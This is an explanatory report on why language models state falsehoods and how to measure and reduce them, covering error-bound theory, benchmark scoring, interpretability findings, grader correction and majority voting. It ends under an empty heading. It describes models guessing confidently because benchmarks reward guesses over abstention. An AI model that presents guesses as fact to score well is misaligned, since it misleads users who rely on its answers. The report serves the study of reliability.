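# Reducing factual errors in language models through verification, voting and compute allocation

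## Why language models state false things with confidence

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do many tools that summarise documents, write software or answer questions about medicine and law. These systems sometimes make false statements in the same fluent, assured tone as true ones. Researchers usually call these factual errors "hallucinations".

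No training method has yet eliminated factual errors, so much of the practical work builds a system around the model. Such a system may sample several answers to a question and return the most common, pass each answer to a checker, look up each statement in a long answer, or return no answer when the doubt is too great. These methods all use computation, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The right choice depends on what kind of errors the model makes, so it makes sense to begin with their causes.

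A factual error is a statement by a model that is false, or that lacks support in the source it is supposed to be based on. For example, if a model summarises a contract and adds a clause about late fees that the contract does not contain, it has made an error even if the company does charge late fees. A long answer can mix true and false statements, so it helps to speak of claims, which are single statements that a reader can check separately.

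### From probabilities to sentences

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. The program running the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. An answer produced this way is called a sample. Because the picks are random, two samples for the same question may give different answers.

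Random sampling explains much of the confident tone. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known person, and the model spreads its probability thinly over many dates. Sampling picks one of them, and the model states it as flatly as it would state Einstein's birthday, with no sign of the uncertainty in the probabilities.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to give high probability to the text of a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of that corpus. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it on further examples and rewarding answers that graders prefer.

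Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is well calibrated if about 30% of the answers it gives with 30% confidence are correct. Calibration is a much weaker property than accuracy. A model with no information about birthdays that gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

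### A floor under the errors of a base model

The best-known theoretical account of factual errors starts from that gap between calibration and accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology argue that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. They reach this conclusion by comparing the task of generating valid text with the task of classifying a finished text as valid or invalid. Generating is in a sense at least as hard, because a model that generates only valid text must somehow exclude the invalid candidates.

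The comparison becomes exact because any language model can double as a classifier. One reads off the probability that the model gives to a piece of text and labels the text "valid" if the probability exceeds a threshold. Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into the valid ones, V, and the erroneous ones, E. The training text comes only from V. The test for the classifier is an even mixture: half the items come from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly from E. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Write m for the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong, and g for the probability that the model, when it generates, produces an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

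g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability that the true distribution of text gives to them.

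The inequality follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. It can reject valid text outside the confident set or accept an error inside it. Half the test is valid text and half is errors, so 2m equals the share of valid text outside the set plus the share of all errors inside it.

- Each error inside the set has a model probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors inside is therefore no larger than the probability that the model generates one of them.
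- The share of true text outside the set differs by at most δ from the probability that the model generates something outside it. Whatever the model generates there is either an error or a valid text, and the valid texts there have at most |V|/|E| of probability between them.

Adding these gives 2m ≤ g + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the inequality. When prompts are included, the inequality keeps the same form, but |V|/|E| is replaced by the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

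A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, and the floor allows for this because the model's δ is large. Suppose the training text answers 90% of questions and gives "I don't know" for the other 10%. The model's confident set then contains only "I don't know", to which the model gives probability 1 and the training distribution gives 0.1, so δ is 0.9. As a classifier, the model rejects every real answer, which makes m equal to 0.45. Twice 0.45 minus 0.9 is zero, so the floor vanishes.

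So the result is informative only when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ in base models. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that occurs. They consider multiplying the probabilities of everything in the confident set by a common factor and rescaling the rest to fit, and show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. If δ were not close to zero, this kind of rescaling would lower the loss, so training would not have reached a minimum. They also reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, was less so.

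### Facts that occur once

The inequality turns a question about generation into one about classification, and statisticians know a good deal about what causes classification errors. Arbitrary facts are the clearest case. A model that has seen enough text can judge the spelling of a word it has never met, because spelling follows patterns. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a person's birthday from the rest of the training text if it is missing.

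How much is missing? Alan Turing found an estimate that needs only the sample at hand: the probability that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. Kalai and Vempala applied the idea to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extends their result to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". Let s be the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number n of training examples. For arbitrary facts, with probability of at least 99%,

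g ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Suppose a corpus holds 100 million statements of birthdays, and 30 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, so s is 0.30. The term 2/364 is about 0.005, and the term in n is about 0.015. If the base model is calibrated, so that δ is zero, it will err on at least 28% of birthday questions drawn from the same source. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about s, so the best achievable rate in this example is between 28% and roughly 30%. With only ten thousand statements and the same s, the term in n alone would be 0.90, which would make the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

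Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship experimentally. They trained bigram models, very simple language models that predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film facts from IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. The researchers controlled the singleton rate by varying how often facts were repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false facts in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. That slope is only half what the bound would suggest without its correction terms. The result is still compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate.

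Miao and Kearns then made calibration worse on purpose. They repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about some well-learned facts, and errors fell by up to 40%. In fine-tuning experiments with modern transformer models, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. These results are decent support for the trade-off between calibration and errors, though the experimenters built the training data to fit the theory. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the evidence as a series of simulations. The version of the experiment published in February 2026 also lists reviewers whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala, so it is not a fully independent check.

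### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

A base model guesses because its training text mostly contains answers. Post-training could teach it to stop, but Kalai and colleagues think the main obstacle is how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average, while abstaining (withholding an answer or admitting ignorance) earns none. Guessing is therefore the better policy whenever q is above zero, even for an unknown birthday, where q is 1 in 365.

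"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with errors. The paper proposes changing the scoring of mainstream benchmarks so that a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention, and stating the required confidence in the question.

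OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper, illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%. In every hundred questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 2 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones. This 2025 comparison is an illustration, not a controlled experiment, because the models differ in much besides their readiness to guess. It does show that models with similar accuracy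 scores can have very different error rates.

### Familiar names and a default refusal

The statistical account treats the model as a black box. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, have studied the computation inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports in full their experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) summarises them. The researchers trace how features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, strengthen or suppress one another.

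This model declines to answer by default. A group of connected features is active from the start and pushes the model to output that it lacks the information. When a question is about something well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities activates and suppresses the refusal, so the model answers. The model declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize.

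When the researchers manually activated the features for a known answer, or suppressed those for an unknown name, the model stated quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. This evidence is stronger than a correlation because changing the features changed the behaviour. The same failure also occurs without intervention. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the feature for known entities can still become active and suppress the refusal, and the model then invents a plausible answer.

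If this account is right, post-training has given the model something like the habit of abstaining that Kalai and colleagues ask for, but the switch responds to familiarity, an imperfect stand-in for knowledge. A half-familiar name is therefore more likely to lead to a false answer than an unknown one. It is hard to say how far the finding carries over to other models. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, that some of what it reveals may be an artefact of the tools, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work.

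### Objections to the statistical account

The theorem concerns calibrated base models, but almost nobody uses a base model to answer questions. Post-training disturbs calibration, as the GPT-4 measurements show, and once δ is large the inequality no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues accept this and reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their example is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, says that post-training could in principle reduce the rate to zero. The theorem is best read as an account of where errors originate, since it sets no minimum error rate for a finished product that is allowed to decline to answer.

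The theory's definition of an error also raises a difficulty. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under the 2023 framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. That framework also had no prompts. The 2025 version adds prompts and lets V contain anything valid, but it still assumes that the training text has no errors, which is not true of any real corpus. Its authors reply that false training text should only raise error rates, so a lower bound proved for clean text still holds. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but it leaves the size of real error rates open.

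New scoring rules might not do much by themselves. Guessing maximises the expected score when a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, but the claim that this keeps actual models guessing is a hypothesis about how developers train and select them. Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's own comparison is mixed evidence for the hypothesis, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions when the usual leaderboards gave it no credit for doing so. Developers can evidently reduce errors before the benchmarks change, with some loss of rank. The authors respond that incentives across the whole field matter, and that a few special tests for hallucination have little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

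Better scoring also gives a model a reason to abstain but no way to tell when it should. The half-familiar names are a case where a model can't tell. OpenAI replies that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer, and that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. In its example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. The example is fair, but it shows that partial knowledge is the hard case, and capable models have partial knowledge of most questions people ask them.

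Many errors have nothing to do with rare facts. A model may reason badly or misread a document it was given. Kalai and colleagues argue that the general inequality, unlike the singleton bound, covers any cause of misclassification, including a model of the wrong form. The trigram models of the 1980s, for example, chose each word from only the two words before it. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". It must be wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much text it was trained on. Modern models have similar trouble counting letters, because they receive a word like DEEPSEEK as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

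This reply makes the theory broader but less informative. For a misread contract or a faulty deduction, the theory implies that a model will make errors if it cannot tell valid from invalid, but it gives no figure comparable to the singleton rate. It does not cover some errors, such as those that occur when a user asks about "phones" but means landlines, and nothing in the question shows that the answer is wrong. It also counts any response containing a falehood as one error, so it treats a biography with one false date the same as a biography with ten. Several studies have found that access to a search engine reduces errors, but the authors note that when a search gives no clear answer, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

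### Errors that vary and errors that recur

These causes produce different patterns of error when a model answers the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading openly available model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. The model had no information about the date, so it spread its probability across the calendar and made a varying error, giving a different answer each time.

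When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The correct number is 1. Another sample adds no new information here, because the error comes from how the model handles the question and recurs every time. Misconceptions copied from training text can also cause recurring errors. If the corpus repeats a popular falsehood often enough, the model will give it high probability and produce it repeatedly.

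The difference between errors that recur across samples and errors that vary is one of degree, and a single answer can contain both. In the example of the half-familiar name, the model processes the question the same way for each sample, so it will probably fail to refuse every time, but the details it invents may well differ. An error can also recur in one model and not appear in another, as in the letter-count example.

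How easily errors can be caught from outside the model depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of samples. If the other 60% are scattered over dozens of different wrong answers, the correct answer is still the most common, and the disagreement among samples is a warning. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer is the most common, and drawing more samples only makes it look better established. Exposing the error then takes a check that does not share the fault, such as a search, a calculation or a model that makes different errors.

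## Measuring the error rate before changing anything

A developer needs to measure a system's error rate before trying to reduce it. Otherwise she can't tell whether voting or a checker helped, or whether the later questions were easier. Published error rates are a poor substitute for her own measurement. In 2026 they range from about 4% to well over 60% for leading models, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers counted.

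### Collecting a pilot

The measurement starts with a pilot, a small set of questions with known answers. The developer first has to choose whether to grade whole answers or single claims, because the two give very different error rates for the same text. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of containing at least one false claim. The developer should count answers to learn how often a report needs correcting, or claims to learn how far to trust a given sentence.

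The questions should resemble real use, so the best source is usually a log of what people have asked. Questions about half-familiar subjects need particular attention. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to give false answers about the obscure ones, which fits Anthropic's account that familiar names suppress a model's refusal to answer. A pilot that used only famous facts and a few invented names would therefore miss many of the errors.

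The known answers can also be wrong. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, are faulty. GPT-5-thinking with web search scores 95.1% on that test, so faulty items could account for more than half of its remaining errors.

Each answer then gets a grade of correct, wrong or withheld. The developer should decide in advance how to treat answers that are partly right, because she may be tempted to be lenient once she sees the results. Finally, she sets aside part of the pilot, perhaps 200 questions out of 500, and doesn't use it until she has finished adjusting the system.

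### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a system answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and doesn't answer the other 40. The wrong answers are 10% of all questions, 16.7% of the questions it answered (10 out of 60) and 20% of the questions it did not answer correctly (10 out of 50). People call each of these figures the error rate or hallucination rate.

They can even rank two systems in opposite orders. System B below gives as many wrong answers as system A but withholds far fewer answers.

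| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, withheld (per 100 questions) | 50, 10, 40 | 85, 10, 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 20% | 66.7% |

Most users would prefer system B, which gives 35 more correct answers and no more wrong ones. But B looks more than three times worse on the last measure, which covers only what a system does when it lacks the right answer. That is reasonable to study, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will read something false. The share of answered questions that are wrong is closer to what a user needs, since it is the chance that an answer on the screen is wrong. It should be reported with the answer rate, the share of all questions that the system answers (60% for A and 95% for B), because a system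 can lower its error rate by answering only easy questions. Reporting all three counts is safest, since readers can then calculate any of the rates.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Grading by hand is slow. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and check the claims in ten responses. Most developers therefore grade with a language model, which also makes mistakes.

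The developer can correct for those mistakes if she knows how often they happen. Let e be the true error rate, t the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f the share of right answers that it wrongly flags. The grader marks as wrong a share

m = t·e + f·(1 − e)

of all answers. Solving for e gives

e = (m − f)/(t − f)

Suppose the grader marks 12% of answers wrong, catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 4% of right ones. The true error rate is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.90 − 0.04) = 9.3%. In a thousand answers, 93 are wrong, and the grader catches 84 of them. It also flags 36 of the 907 right answers, so 30% of its 120 flags are false alarms.

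To find t and f, people have to grade a sample of the same answers and compare their verdicts with the grader's. The sample needs to be fairly large. If the 4% false-alarm rate was measured on only 100 right answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 8%, and the corrected error rate from about 5% to 13%. The problem gets worse as a system improves. At a true error rate of 1%, this grader would flag about 4.9% of answers, and four in five of those flags would be false alarms.

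Comparing two versions of a system is easier. If t and f are the same for both, the false alarms cancel and the measured difference is (t − f) times the true one, or 86% of it here. This assumption fails if the new version makes fewer obvious errors but more subtle ones, because the grader is less likely to catch subtle errors. The new version would then look better than it is.

Published tests often report only how often the grader agrees with people, which is not enough for the correction. In HalluHard, the automatic judge agreed with the human labels on 87.9% of claims when deciding whether a source supported them, and the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. The 12.1% of claims on which the judge disagreed with the human labels include both missed errors and false alarms. If they were all of one kind, the true error rate could be 12 points above or below the reported one, so a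 reported 30% could mean a true rate anywhere from 18% to 42%. The two kinds probably cancel to some extent, but we can't tell how far from the agreement rate alone. That rate was also measured on only about 120 claims, all from the research questions.

Changing the grader can change scores even when the models stay the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, upgraded the graders behind its index of model intelligence. Scores rose slightly, which the company attributed to more robust grading, and the rankings stayed largely the same. A developer who changes graders should therefore regrade the old answers before comparing them with new ones.

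### Allowing for chance

A pilot covers only a few of the questions that users might ask, so its error rate differs by chance from the long-run rate. For n independent questions and an error rate e, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

With 500 questions and an error rate of 10%, the margin is ±2.6 points, so the long-run rate is probably between 7.4% and 12.6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A perfect result on a small pilot is weaker evidence than it looks, since a system with a true error rate of 3% will answer 100 questions without an error about one time in twenty.

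It is hard to detect an improvement by testing two versions on different questions. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 500 questions wrong and the new version gets 35 of another 500 wrong. The difference is 3 percentage points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 3.4 points, so chance could explain it.

Now suppose both versions answer the same 500 questions, with the same totals. Both fail on 30 questions, the old version alone fails on another 20, and the new version alone fails on another 5. Only the 25 questions where the results differ help us judge which version is better. Comparing the versions question by question removes most of the noise caused by differences in difficulty, so the margin of error shrinks to about 1.9 points without the developer writing any more questions. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about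 four times in a thousand.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but claims from the same conversation are not. Fan and colleagues judged up to 1,500 claims from 100 conversations for each of three subjects. At an error rate of 30%, 1,500 independent claims would give a margin of ±2.3 points. If the claims in each conversation were either all correct or all wrong, the sample would effectively be 100 observations, and the margin would be ±9 points. The real margin is between these two. Fan and colleagues call the number of claims statistically meaningful, which is fair for the large differences they report but not for gaps of two or three points.

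Chance is also why part of the pilot is set aside. Suppose a developer tries twenty configurations that all have a true error rate of 10%, and chance affects each one independently. On 500 questions, the luckiest will show an error rate of about 7.5%. If she picks that one and reports its score, she reports an improvement that does not exist. The questions she set aside will give an unbiased estimate of its error rate, provided she uses them only once.

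### Short questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, provides one of the most current sets of figures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools such as web search. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

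The test's net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives none for withheld answers. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. Guessing therefore lowers a model's expected score when the guess is more likely to be wrong than right, unlike on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The "hallucination rate", the last of the three measures above, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that are not correct, including withheld ones.

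Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as its definition suggests, the other shares follow by arithmetic:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
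|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | about 7% | about 24% |
| Hallucination rate as the test defines it | 11% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but also gets many more wrong. The same arithmetic implies that Gemini 4 Argon answers fewer than half the questions correctly, since its net score is not among the top three. Its 4% means it rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

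In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the leaderboard for the older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The model has only about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It answered partially or declined to answer 99% of the questions it didn't get right. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

Models have improved a lot on this test. When the first version came out in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on that version. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the company then removed questions that had become too easy.

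### Long answers with citations

HalluHard is closer to how people use chatbots for research. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

A judge, which is a language model with a search tool, then looks for each cited source and reads the full text where it can. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead looks for software packages or functions that don't exist, and one such error fails the whole response. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the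 first three subjects and all 200 on programming.

The table shows the results for two leading models of late 2025, in percent.

| | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

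The average mixes units, because the first three columns count claims and the fourth counts whole responses. Search helped a lot in research and medicine. It seems to have made GPT-5.2-thinking worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 worse on programming, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

Search helps models find real papers, but they can still attribute to those papers things they don't contain. On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources and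 GPT more research papers. This probably explains much of the gap in unsupported claims, since Claude's sources may have been easier to read.

In the three subjects with citations, error rates rose in later turns. The model's input for each answer includes the whole conversation, with its own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn came back later. This is decent evidence that errors carry over, though the follow-up questions may also have been harder. In programming, the rate fell as the conversations narrowed from building something to fixing one function. A developer whose users hold long conversations should include some in her pilot, since testing only single questions could make the error rate look too low or too high.

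A model's settings can also affect the rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off and between 25.7% and 33.5% with it on. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every effort level tested.

### Repeated questions about public life

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They graded the responses to 22 questions by hand, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

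The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods circulating about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and in one of these it abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

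Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, however often the staff repeat them. Repeating them does show that the same chatbot can be right one day and wrong another, which a single run would miss. A correct answer may also depend on the date and place, so a pilot's list of known answers needs to include both, and someone has to keep it up to date.

### How 4% and 60% can both be true

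The 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and the 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 measure very different things. The first comes from short questions that a model may decline, and its denominator excludes the questions the model got right. The second comes from long answers on specialised subjects, where the model had to recall its sources from memory. It also counts a true claim as a failure if the cited source does not support it. Some of the failures in the 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search may therefore be true claims, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes that figure as incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases.

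Differences between the models explain part of the gap, since Argon is newer. But a single model family's error rate can vary as much between types of question. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models reach an error rate of about 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web browsing. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking without search had an error rate of 64.8%.

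Google's FACTS benchmark allows a comparison across tasks. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores, in percent, where higher is better:

| | From memory | With search | From a given document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

According to the article, the best overall score of 68.8% means that even the leading model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. That may overstate the error rate, because an answer can earn no credit without being false. The scores are still useful for choosing a model if the developer uses the column closest to the tool's task. For a tool that summarises contracts, the column for given documents matters most, and the three models are within 8 points of one another in it. Their scores for answering from memory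 differ by up to 46 points, which would suggest a much bigger difference than the tool's users are likely to see.

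## Sampling several answers and taking a vote

The simplest way to lower a measured error rate is to ask the model the same question several times and return the answer it gives most often. This is called majority voting, or self-consistency. It needs no training, second model or outside source, but sampling five answers takes about five times as much compute as sampling one. Whether it helps depends on how often the model gives the right answer compared with the most common wrong one.

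### The procedure

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method for questions that take several steps of reasoning.

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, and draw N samples at a temperature above zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the samples would be nearly identical. Wang and colleagues mostly used 0.5 or 0.7.
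2. Discard the reasoning and reduce each answer to a comparable form, so that "25", "25.0" and "25 miles" all count as 25.
3. Count how many samples gave each answer.
4. Return the answer with the highest count.

In one of their examples, the model has to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. At temperature zero, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of the samples reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways: one subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45. Both count as votes for 25 because only the final answers are compared.

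With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was much smaller on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where accuracy went from 79.0% to 80.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which usually give most of the benefit.

### Two possible answers

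Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. With five votes, the majority is correct if three, four or five samples are. For any odd number N, the probability of a correct majority is

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N.

| Votes | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
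|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Voting makes a model that is usually right more accurate, and a model that is usually wrong less accurate. To see why, add two votes to an odd number of them. The extra votes can change the result only if one answer leads by exactly one vote and both new votes go to the other. If N = 2M − 1, the chance of gaining a correct result this way minus the chance of losing one is

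P(N + 2) − P(N) = C(2M − 1, M) × pᴹ (1 − p)ᴹ × (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, so each extra pair of votes helps if p is above one half and hurts if p is below it. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a simple guarantee of how fast the accuracy rises. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a single-author theoretical preprint, states it for votes with p above one half:

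P(N) ≥ 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

At p = 0.6, this guarantees 99% accuracy with about 230 votes. The exact formula requires only about 130, so the guarantee is conservative, but it shows how the number of votes needed grows as p approaches one half. The distance from one half is squared, so a model with p = 0.55 needs roughly four times as many votes as one with p = 0.6.

### Many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can pick the right one even if the model is usually wrong, as long as its errors are scattered. In an example from the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model is right in 30% of samples. Suppose its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten alternatives, at 7% each. In 40 samples, the right answer would then get about twelve votes and each wrong one about three, so the right answer would usually win.

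With many samples, the vote returns whichever answer the model is most likely to give. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, so define a hard question as one where some wrong answer is more likely than the right one. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy here, even though the base accuracy is higher than in the textbook's case.

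What matters is the lead θ, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If θ is positive and there are A possible answers, Aksu gives the bound

accuracy ≥ 1 − (A − 1) × exp(−Nθ²/2)

A small lead therefore needs many samples, and a negative lead cannot be overcome by any number of them.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, a synthesis of earlier work without new data, that voting helps with slips in reasoning but not with missing knowledge. They say slips differ between samples, while a gap in knowledge makes every sample fail in the same way. Their conclusion seems right, but their explanation is incomplete, because missing knowledge can also produce varied errors. DeepSeek-V3's wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, all differed. Voting would not have helped there, because being correct did not make a date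 more likely to appear.

### Easy and hard questions together

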